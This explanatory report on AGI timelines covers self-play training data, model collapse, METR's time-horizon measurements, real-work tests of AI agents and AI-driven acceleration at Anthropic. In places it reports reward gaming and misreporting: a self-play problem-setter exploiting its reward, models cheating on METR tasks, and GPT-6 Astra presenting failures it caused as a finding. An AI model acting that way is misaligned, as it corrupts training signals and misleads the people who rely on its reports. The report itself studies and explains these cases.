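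These beliefs are compatible if AI can automate AI research without first learning on the job as people do. Research at an AI company leaves an unusually complete record in code and experiment logs, and many experiments give quick results. The answers to the four questions about missing capabilities may therefore differ by milestone. The figures below are illustrative, and each is conditional on the ones before it.

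| Milestone | Requires live learning | Systems lack enough of it | No scaffold can supply it | Gap closes slowly | Chance of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All white-collar work | 90% | 90% | 50% | 60% | 24% |
| Automated AI research | 50% | 90% | 35% | 60% | 9% |

The first column is high for white-collar work because most jobs last for years and people get good at them through practice. The second is high for both because released models learn well within a session but keep little of it without help. The fourth reflects that contexts and notes are improving quickly, while weight updates still damage old knowledge in small models.

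The scaffold column is the hardest to judge. For white-collar work, raising it from 50% to 80% would raise the chance of delay from 24% to 39%, and lowering it to 25% would cut the chance to 12%. A company could measure it directly by employing an agent for six months, then giving the same new tasks to that agent and to a fresh copy without its notes. If the experienced agent did much better, and kept improving as a human colleague would, the fixed weights would matter much less.

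## Can they generate their own training data?

SEAL's model wrote study notes for itself, a small example of self-generated training data. AI developers want far more of this data because the supply of human-written text is limited.

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), from the research group Epoch AI, forecast that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that models would be using all of that text by some point between 2026 and 2032.

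Two research findings moved the date. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. Models could also learn from the same text several times, which multiplied it by another factor of two to five. Epoch doesn't appear to have revised the estimate since.

Running out of text wouldn't stop progress at once. Companies could train larger models on the same text, and Villalobos and colleagues thought the gains could match those from up to a hundred times more computing before levelling off. They expected progress after 2030 to need something new, such as synthetic data, which a program generates. In 2024 they judged that synthetic data reliably helped only in narrow fields like mathematics and coding.

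Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a computer can score, and these are now in short supply, as text is. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that major laboratories were considering spending more than $1 billion a year on them.

### Generating, checking and training

A program can generate unlimited training data by playing a game against itself. When AlphaZero did this, the rules determined who had won, and training made good moves more likely. Both players were stronger in the next round, so the data improved along with the program.

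In 2022 a method called STaR applied a similar loop to language models. A model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. Then they repeated the process.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does this on a much larger scale. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model attempts a problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. A right attempt therefore scores

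(1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ 1.7,

and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more likely. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing. A problem is only useful while the model sometimes solves it, so an improving model keeps needing harder problems.

### A model that sets its own problems

In most such training, people supply the problems and their answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model do both jobs, with a computer running the code to check it. Each round works like this:

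1. The model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program to get the output. The software discards programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The model sees part of the problem and has to work out the rest.
4. Python checks the answer, and the algorithm updates the model on both its setting and its solving.

For example, a program might sort a list and remove duplicates, so [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3]. The model may have to predict the output, or find any input that produces [1, 3]. In a third kind of problem, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on examples it hasn't seen.

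The solver gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. The problem-setter's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver never succeeds, so the setter gains most from problems the solver can only occasionally solve. If the solver makes eight attempts at each problem, the setter gets 0.125 for a problem solved seven times and 0.875 for one solved once.

The researchers provided one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The table compares the result with two models that learned from problems people wrote or chose.

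| Model with 7 billion weights | Human-curated problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, before this training | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 in coding | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 in mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The gain of 15 points in mathematics is the most impressive result, since the model had practised only on code. Training on human-curated mathematics problems still produced a model that was better at mathematics.

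"Zero data" also applies only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text. The gains depended on the starting model. Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2, compared with 4.5 from a method that used problems supplied by people.

### Why self-play stalls

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave the two roles to separate models and counted the solver's most common answer as correct, instead of using a code checker. A model with 4 billion weights gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 7.5 on general reasoning. But if the solver gives the same wrong answer in six of ten attempts, training rewards the mistake. Liu and colleagues warn that self-play without outside material can't pose challenges beyond what the model already knows and tends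 to amplify its errors.

A perfect checker doesn't fully solve this problem, because the setter can still produce correct but useless problems. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* using Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In long runs, the setter learned to earn its reward by posing needlessly complicated theorems. By the end, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions made up of alternatives joined by "or".

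To fix this, they added a third role, a guide that scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a target problem the solver hasn't yet solved. The software multiplies this score by the reward for difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, a problem that earned 0.8 for difficulty but only 0.1 from the guide would give the setter a reward of 0.08.

After 200 rounds, a prover with 7 billion weights had solved more of the 3,323 target problems than a model with 671 billion weights could in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which had trained on those problems and generated 6.3 million proof attempts. In a fairer comparison, Bailey and colleagues estimate that self-play with the guide would eventually solve 7% more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model.

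In August 2026, SPADE extended self-play from single problems to whole practice environments. A model writes a program that simulates a task with many steps, along with a hint for solving it. The model then tries the task with and without the hint, and its reward for designing the task is the difference between the two success rates. If it succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without, the reward is 0.5. The reward is zero if the task is impossible or if the model can always do it without the hint.

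SPADE's 30-billion-parameter model beat the best alternative that used a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight tests. But the method worked well only when the designer drew on documents from a large collection of pretraining text, so it gets more out of human writing but still depends on it.

### Model collapse

Training on model output can also make a model worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before. This process removes rare material first and eventually most of the text's variety.

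The normal distribution, or bell curve, shows why. Start with a variance of 1, draw 100 samples and fit a new curve to them. Then draw 100 samples from the new curve, and so on. The average of a sample lies slightly closer to its own points than the true average does, so the measured spread is a little too small. If the variance is the mean squared distance from the sample average, its expected value falls by a factor of 99/100 each round. After 100 rounds it is

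0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A typical run keeps only about 13% of the original variance, but a few runs that keep much more raise the average to this figure. A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, stops the expected variance from falling. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even then the variance almost surely shrinks to zero eventually, because nothing restores what a sample misses. Similarly, a word with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing has a 90% chance of being missing from 100 independent draws. If it is missing, a model that estimated its probabilities only from those draws would never produce it again.

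Keeping some original data prevents this. Suppose 10 of the 100 samples in each round come from the original curve. If the current variance is v, the next expected variance is at least

0.99 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v),

which settles at about 0.91 instead of falling towards zero. In the language experiment, training only on generated text worsened perplexity by 20 to 28 points, from a starting value of 34 (lower is better). When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the damage was minor.

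This matters for anyone collecting text from the web, where one in three new pages shows signs of AI generation, according to *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026). But older human text remains available as new pages appear. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data…* cites Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found no collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside human data instead of replacing it. It also reports that Nvidia has released a synthetic pretraining collection of about 10 trillion tokens, so companies already use such data on a large scale.

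Checking the output helps in a different way, by bringing in information that the model didn't supply. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right. Training on all of them would mean training on 40% errors. If a checker accepts 99% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, the share of errors among those it accepts is

(0.4 × 0.02) ÷ (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.99) ≈ 1.3%.

A checker doesn't keep answers varied, though, since a model can pass it with the same kind of answer every time. Bailey and colleagues found that some training methods made the solver's attempts so alike that the setter received too little useful feedback. Developers may therefore need original data or a reward for variety, even where a checker is almost perfect.

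### New ability, or better use of the old?

Self-generated data would matter less for AGI if it only taught a model to use abilities it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers did better on the first attempt than the base models they were built from, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

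An invented example shows how this can happen. A model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises that chance to 90% on 70 of the problems but lowers it to zero on the other 30. The average first-attempt score rises from 5% to 63%. With 128 attempts per problem, however, the original model solves nearly all 100, because its chance of solving a given problem at least once is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸ ≈ 99.9%, while the trained model still solves only 70.

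Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one test. The starting model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. They also found that learning from a stronger model's answers (distillation) did extend what a model could solve.

One reply is that these training runs didn't give models a path to harder problems. A model trained with an algorithm like GRPO learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but training on a series of easier problems may bring the hard one within reach. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* supports this view, since training on problems the system set for itself raised the estimated limit on what the solver could prove. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also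 argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its initial abilities.

Another reply concerns combinations of skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes studies in which reinforcement learning appeared to build complex new abilities from simple ones. If a model gets each step of a 20-step proof right 70% of the time, its chance of completing the proof is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. If training improves every step to 95%, the chance rises to 36%. The model can then complete a proof that it almost never could before, without having learned any new kind of step.

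The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training mostly sharpens skills the model already has but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. That seems right for the experiments so far, most of which used small models and far less training than the leading companies can afford.

The mathematical results of 2026 make the pessimistic view harder to hold. No human text contained the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI's unreleased model produced. The model may have had a tiny chance of writing the proof before reinforcement learning, but that sense of having an ability is too weak to be useful, because a laboratory can't wait for a one-in-a-trillion success. Yue and colleagues concede that with enough attempts even random text would include a correct solution.

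The proof doesn't show how much human data and human-written problems each contributed to the training, so it isn't evidence that models can be trained without either. It also comes from a field with unusually good ways to check answers.

### What else can a computer check?

Researchers have begun to extend the loop to office work. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions they generate, using a search engine as the outside source of information. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) has agents generate long tasks that involve several apps. Its software scores an attempt by comparing the final state of the apps with a reference state, so it can check whether a meeting is in the calendar at the right time.

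The calendar couldn't show whether the meeting was worth holding. Much professional work has this problem. A computer can check that a legal brief cites real cases, but not easily whether it will persuade a judge. A company could have another model grade the work, but a model trained on those grades may learn to exploit the grader, as Bailey's problem-setter learned to exploit its reward. The company could instead wait for the real outcome, but that can take months or years.

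*G-Zero* (2026) attempts self-play for open-ended writing without an outside checker. It warns that strong filtering is still essential to avoid model collapse. A filter that relies on the same model's judgement can miss the flaws that the model missed when writing.

### Sutton and Javed's objection

Richard Sutton's complaint that synthetic data is "a big mistake" is especially strong when the data must represent people. He told Sequoia Capital's podcast that there is no way to have synthetic data for "other people's minds", according to The Next Web. A model can invent a million customers, but they will behave according to the model's predictions, and real customers may behave differently.

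His broader argument, that any simulator is far simpler than the world, is correct, but a model could still learn something useful from one. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model can learn without any examples from the world. One randomly initialised network wrote small programs, and another learned to predict their output. The researchers rewarded output that helped the second network keep improving in the same direction, because rewarding programs for being hard to predict would have encouraged random noise.

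The second network became better at predicting real text, images, music and speech, although it had never trained on any of them. The first network also found programs for mathematical patterns such as the Fibonacci sequence within 512 rounds. Random search would have needed more than 53,000 on average.

These networks had fewer than 25 million weights, so the method may not work in networks large enough to be useful. Still, the experiment distinguishes general patterns from facts about a particular world. Patterns such as repetition and nesting occur in many kinds of data, and a computer can generate practice at recognising them. Cowsik and colleagues acknowledge that facts about a particular world have to come from that world. Self-play can't reveal, for example, which supplier has started delivering late.

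Sutton also objects that someone must decide which synthetic data to generate, which brings human judgement back into the process. Self-play partly answers this by letting the model choose its own problems, but people still design the rewards. Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems during a long test run and rewrote the guide's instructions when they saw flaws. Cowsik and colleagues chose their reward after trying several.

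As agents work, companies can also collect the real experience that Sutton favours and use it to train later versions. His argument is therefore strongest against relying on simulations alone. It doesn't show that practice in mathematics or programming is wasted, and The Next Web notes that his objection is weakest in those fields because their answers can be checked.

### How much this could delay AGI

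None of the main definitions of AGI requires a system to produce its own training data. A model that learned everything from human examples could do most jobs. The ability matters because companies may need it to build AGI, particularly if suitable human data runs short.

AI models can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, though they still build on human text. They are much worse at it where nobody can score an answer quickly. Companies can fill some of that gap by paying experts to build tasks and by collecting records of real work, but both cost more and grow more slowly than self-play. Since 2025, progress has been rapid on tasks with checkable results and hard to measure elsewhere.

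For AI that could do all white-collar work, one might put the chance that it needs much better self-generated data at 50%, the chance that present methods fall short at 70%, the chance that human-made tasks and records can't make up the difference at 50%, and the chance that progress is slow at 60%. With each figure conditional on those before it, the chance of delay is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 11%.

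The chance should be lower for automated AI research, because code and experiments provide many of the checks. Much of the 11% also overlaps with the risk from a lack of live learning, since slow feedback hampers both live learning and generating training data.

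## Do measured gains carry over to real work?

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can score. Such tasks are also the easiest for companies to train AI on, so AI may improve faster on them than on other work. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

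### How METR measures a time horizon

Many forecasts of AGI rely on METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human takes. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

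METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group arrives at the figure.

1. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has succeeded, a researcher estimates the time.
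2. The model attempts each task about six times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. Programs and people look for passes that the model got by cheating, and reviewers re-score the ones they confirm.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length.

The curve has two adjustable numbers. One is h, the 50% horizon, and the other is β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success on a task of length t is

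p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here is what the formula predicts for an invented model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

This model has a 12-hour horizon and still fails about one 15-minute task in eleven. Its 80% horizon is much shorter:

12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.2 hours.

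An employer who can't check everything would care more about a model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, than its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% ones. Many jobs need more than 80% reliability, but a 99% horizon is nearly impossible to measure. METR (2026) estimates that it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. If even 2% of those tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

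A model with a 50% success rate can also be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

### The trend and its uncertainty

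| Model | 50% horizon | METR's estimate dates from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes | March 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | February 2026 |

The 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019. By early 2026 the pace looked faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that year's first update, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, which is a doubling every

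12 ÷ log₂ 10 ≈ 3.6 months.

The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending and companies could no longer increase it so quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. It summarises an MIT Technology Review report on METR's November update.

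METR has had trouble keeping up with the models. Its suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

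The estimate for Opus 4.6 shows how hard time horizons are to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the fast rate. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved several of the hardest. METR's David Rein warned that the estimate is extremely noisy, Understanding AI reports. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally either. But in January she had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and a few weeks later she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

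The measured horizon also depends on the curve fitted to the results. In an analysis of its own method, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, it made the fitted curve steeper and lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public had a larger effect, cutting the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

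Cheating can have a similar effect because the curve is so shallow. Say the invented model passed 60% of its attempts at 12-hour tasks. If those were the only data and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would be

12 × (0.6/0.4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 24 hours.

If reviewers then found that one in six of those passes was a cheat, success would drop to 50% and the horizon would halve. A real fit uses tasks of every length, so the horizon would change less, but near the frontier it still depends a good deal on how well reviewers catch cheats. METR (2026) dropped some tasks when it revised the suite in January, partly because models could easily cheat on them.

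The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense, because if METR had estimated every task to be twice as long as it really is, every model's horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. METR may have introduced one by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

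### From a week to a year

A working week is about 40 hours and a working year about 2,000. Going from one to the other takes

log₂(2,000 ÷ 40) = log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings,

or roughly 20 months at 3.6 months each and 40 months at seven. If some model had a 40-hour horizon at the end of 2026, the faster rate would produce a year-long horizon around September 2028 and the slower one in the spring of 2030. An error in the starting point matters less than one might expect. If the true horizon were lower by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the trend would need another 1.2 doublings, which is four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

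The meaning of a 2,000-hour horizon is less clear. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, few people ever do a 2,000-hour task. A support agent's year consists of thousands of short calls, and an AI might handle those without a long horizon, provided it keeps what it learns from one call to the next. An engineer's year-long project is closer to one long task, but METR points out that most work that takes people months requires collaboration, whereas its own tasks are self-contained.

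METR also gives reasons why an AI with an eight-hour horizon couldn't do a typical job with eight-hour days. The people METR timed for comparison know nothing about the project beforehand, so they resemble new hires or freelancers. A programmer who wrote the code might finish in two hours what takes a contractor eight, so an AI that only matches the contractor would look much less impressive to that programmer's manager. The tasks are also cleaner than most work, with a clear goal and an automatic check. In the 2025 paper, models did much worse on the messier tasks, and METR later found that scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running tests on it.

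None of this would delay AGI for very long if AI's time horizon on messy work were shorter than on clean work by a constant factor. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed in length. If the horizon for real work were 30 times shorter but grew just as fast, it would be about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at the fast rate and almost three years at the slow one. The dispute is over whether the horizon for real work is growing as fast.

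Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that measured gains don't carry over to real work. He compares the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks with data on how agents perform on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For similar models, he finds that the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's, and that the gap is widening. His benchmark horizons don't come from METR's measurements. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into hours, so any error in the conversion also affects the ratios.

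The internal data are useful even without the conversion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. The first two rows below come from The Rundown AI's account, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two come from drawing METR's curve through each pair of figures, with the tasks placed at the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

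| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On these numbers, the 50% horizon for real work at OpenAI doubled about every five months, well within the range of the METR trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Both sides therefore have a point, since agents are quickly getting better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but their reliability on short ones is improving much more slowly. This is a rough calculation with only two data points per curve. The 80% figures are extrapolated far beyond the data, though they are close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply for OpenAI.

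The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved, or they may have begun to delegate harder ones, which would lower it. Naam lists another objection to his argument, that some real tasks are impossible. If a quarter of the requests were impossible, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any task length. METR mostly avoids this problem by using tasks that somebody has completed.

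Averages like these also hide large differences between kinds of work. In the same OpenAI data, agents managed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models) (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

### Tests that hold AI to an employee's standard

Epoch AI tried to test models on something closer to a real job. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the criteria they would apply to a colleague. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

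*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1, after seeing many examples of Epoch's style, produced a cluttered graphic where a human designer made a clean, simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at anything that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

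*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the trial in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that the models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job, as Hong and colleagues point out, since they may be meeting the easier criteria. There is also an arithmetical reason. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently, the chance that it meets all ten is

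0.65¹⁰ ≈ 1.3%.

At 93% per criterion the chance would be about one in two. Most of the improvement in usable work therefore comes near the end, and a model could go from useless to useful on a given task within a release or two. It has already happened once. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and the staff have partly automated that step. (Removing finished tasks also keeps the average down, though putting one solved task back among eleven that average 65% would raise it only to 68%.)

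Epoch is a small research organisation that writes about AI, and 11 tasks can't represent the economy. If anything, they probably overstate how well the models would do across the economy, because the work is entirely digital and much of it is programming.

METR's November update gives similar evidence about judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier models were clearly below it. Both findings can be true only if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on this kind of work will remain hard to establish, which would make it hard to use them to predict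 when AGI will arrive.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. According to results quoted in a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. The agents tested used 2025 models, so the results are weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 would perform.

In a simulated office, a program can check the result of an agent's work. ORGWorld puts agents through nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow the organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Even Fable's failure rate, about three days in ten, would probably get a human employee fired. But scores vary so widely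 that an average model's score is a poor guide to what the best can do.

Reliability is part of the gap between benchmarks and real work, along with difficulty. Someone who processes invoices, for example, has to get the easy ones right all day. In its analysis of its own method, METR notes that models occasionally fail tasks that ought to be very easy. People do too, and METR cites research suggesting that they fail trivial tasks between 0.5% and 1% of the time. To replace a person at such work, a model therefore only has to be about as dependable as they are.

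### Robots and driverless cars

Definitions of AGI differ on whether physical work counts. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it, as do the directors of the DeepMind Institute and the AI Futures Project's milestone for white-collar work. OpenAI's charter, read literally, includes it.

Robots do best in controlled settings. A factory arm can repeat one movement all day because every part arrives in the same place. The coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

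Driverless cars are much further along. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Yet in December 2025 the company recalled its software after some cars drove past stopped school buses. A system can be safer than people on average and still mishandle a situation that most drivers would recognise at once. Waymo's cars show that machines can do a skilled physical job, but they are specialised, so they don't show that a general system can do one.

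### Growth and productivity

If AI were already doing a large share of paid work, the effect should be visible in economic statistics. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the list of benchmarks on which it beats people, and call this a "productivity paradox". Fast growth in total output wouldn't prove that AI is doing much paid work, because building data centres counts as output whether or not anyone finds the AI useful.

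Output per hour worked is the better statistic for this purpose, and it rules out the claim that AI has already taken over half of all the work people used to do. If it had, and total output had stayed the same, output per human hour would have doubled, and nothing close to that has happened. But the charter defines AGI by what systems can do, and a system could be able to do most jobs for years before employers let it do them. Employers first have to find out what it can do, connect it to their records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and reorganise the work around it.

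Even a useful technology can be invisible in such statistics at first. Imagine that AI halves the time needed for a tenth of all work, and that a fifth of firms use it. The saving is

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1% of hours.

Spread over three years, that adds about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which ordinary variation could easily hide. Epoch's trial suggests another reason for delay, since work that meets two-thirds of an employer's criteria still needs someone to find and fix what falls short. By the same reasoning, the effect could grow quickly once models meet the standard for many tasks at about the same time, with little sign of it beforehand in the productivity figures.

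## Is AI speeding up its own development, and what could slow it?

AI's effect on productivity should be easiest to find at AI companies, even if it is hard to find in national statistics. Much of their work is programming, and their staff can use unreleased models. The case for AGI within a few years depends on that effect being large and continuing to grow.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

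The most detailed outside assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, though METR neither requested nor received access to test them.

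According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The part of the evidence that METR could publish rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

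| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5x–2.8x |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1x–2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

The 95% interval is too narrow for most purposes because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Varying those choices gives a range from 1.1x, which would mean Anthropic has barely sped up, to 2.9x. METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

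METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look too large. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone could still be right.

A single lucky model could also produce a high figure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Claude Mythos Preview may have jumped ahead because Anthropic trained a larger model with more computing power than usual, and that progress might then fall back. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. The unreleased models matter here too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by the old pace, but that this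 reading fails once the internal models are added. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

METR subjectively estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that people were once put off some experiments by a day or two of programming, but now tested many more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

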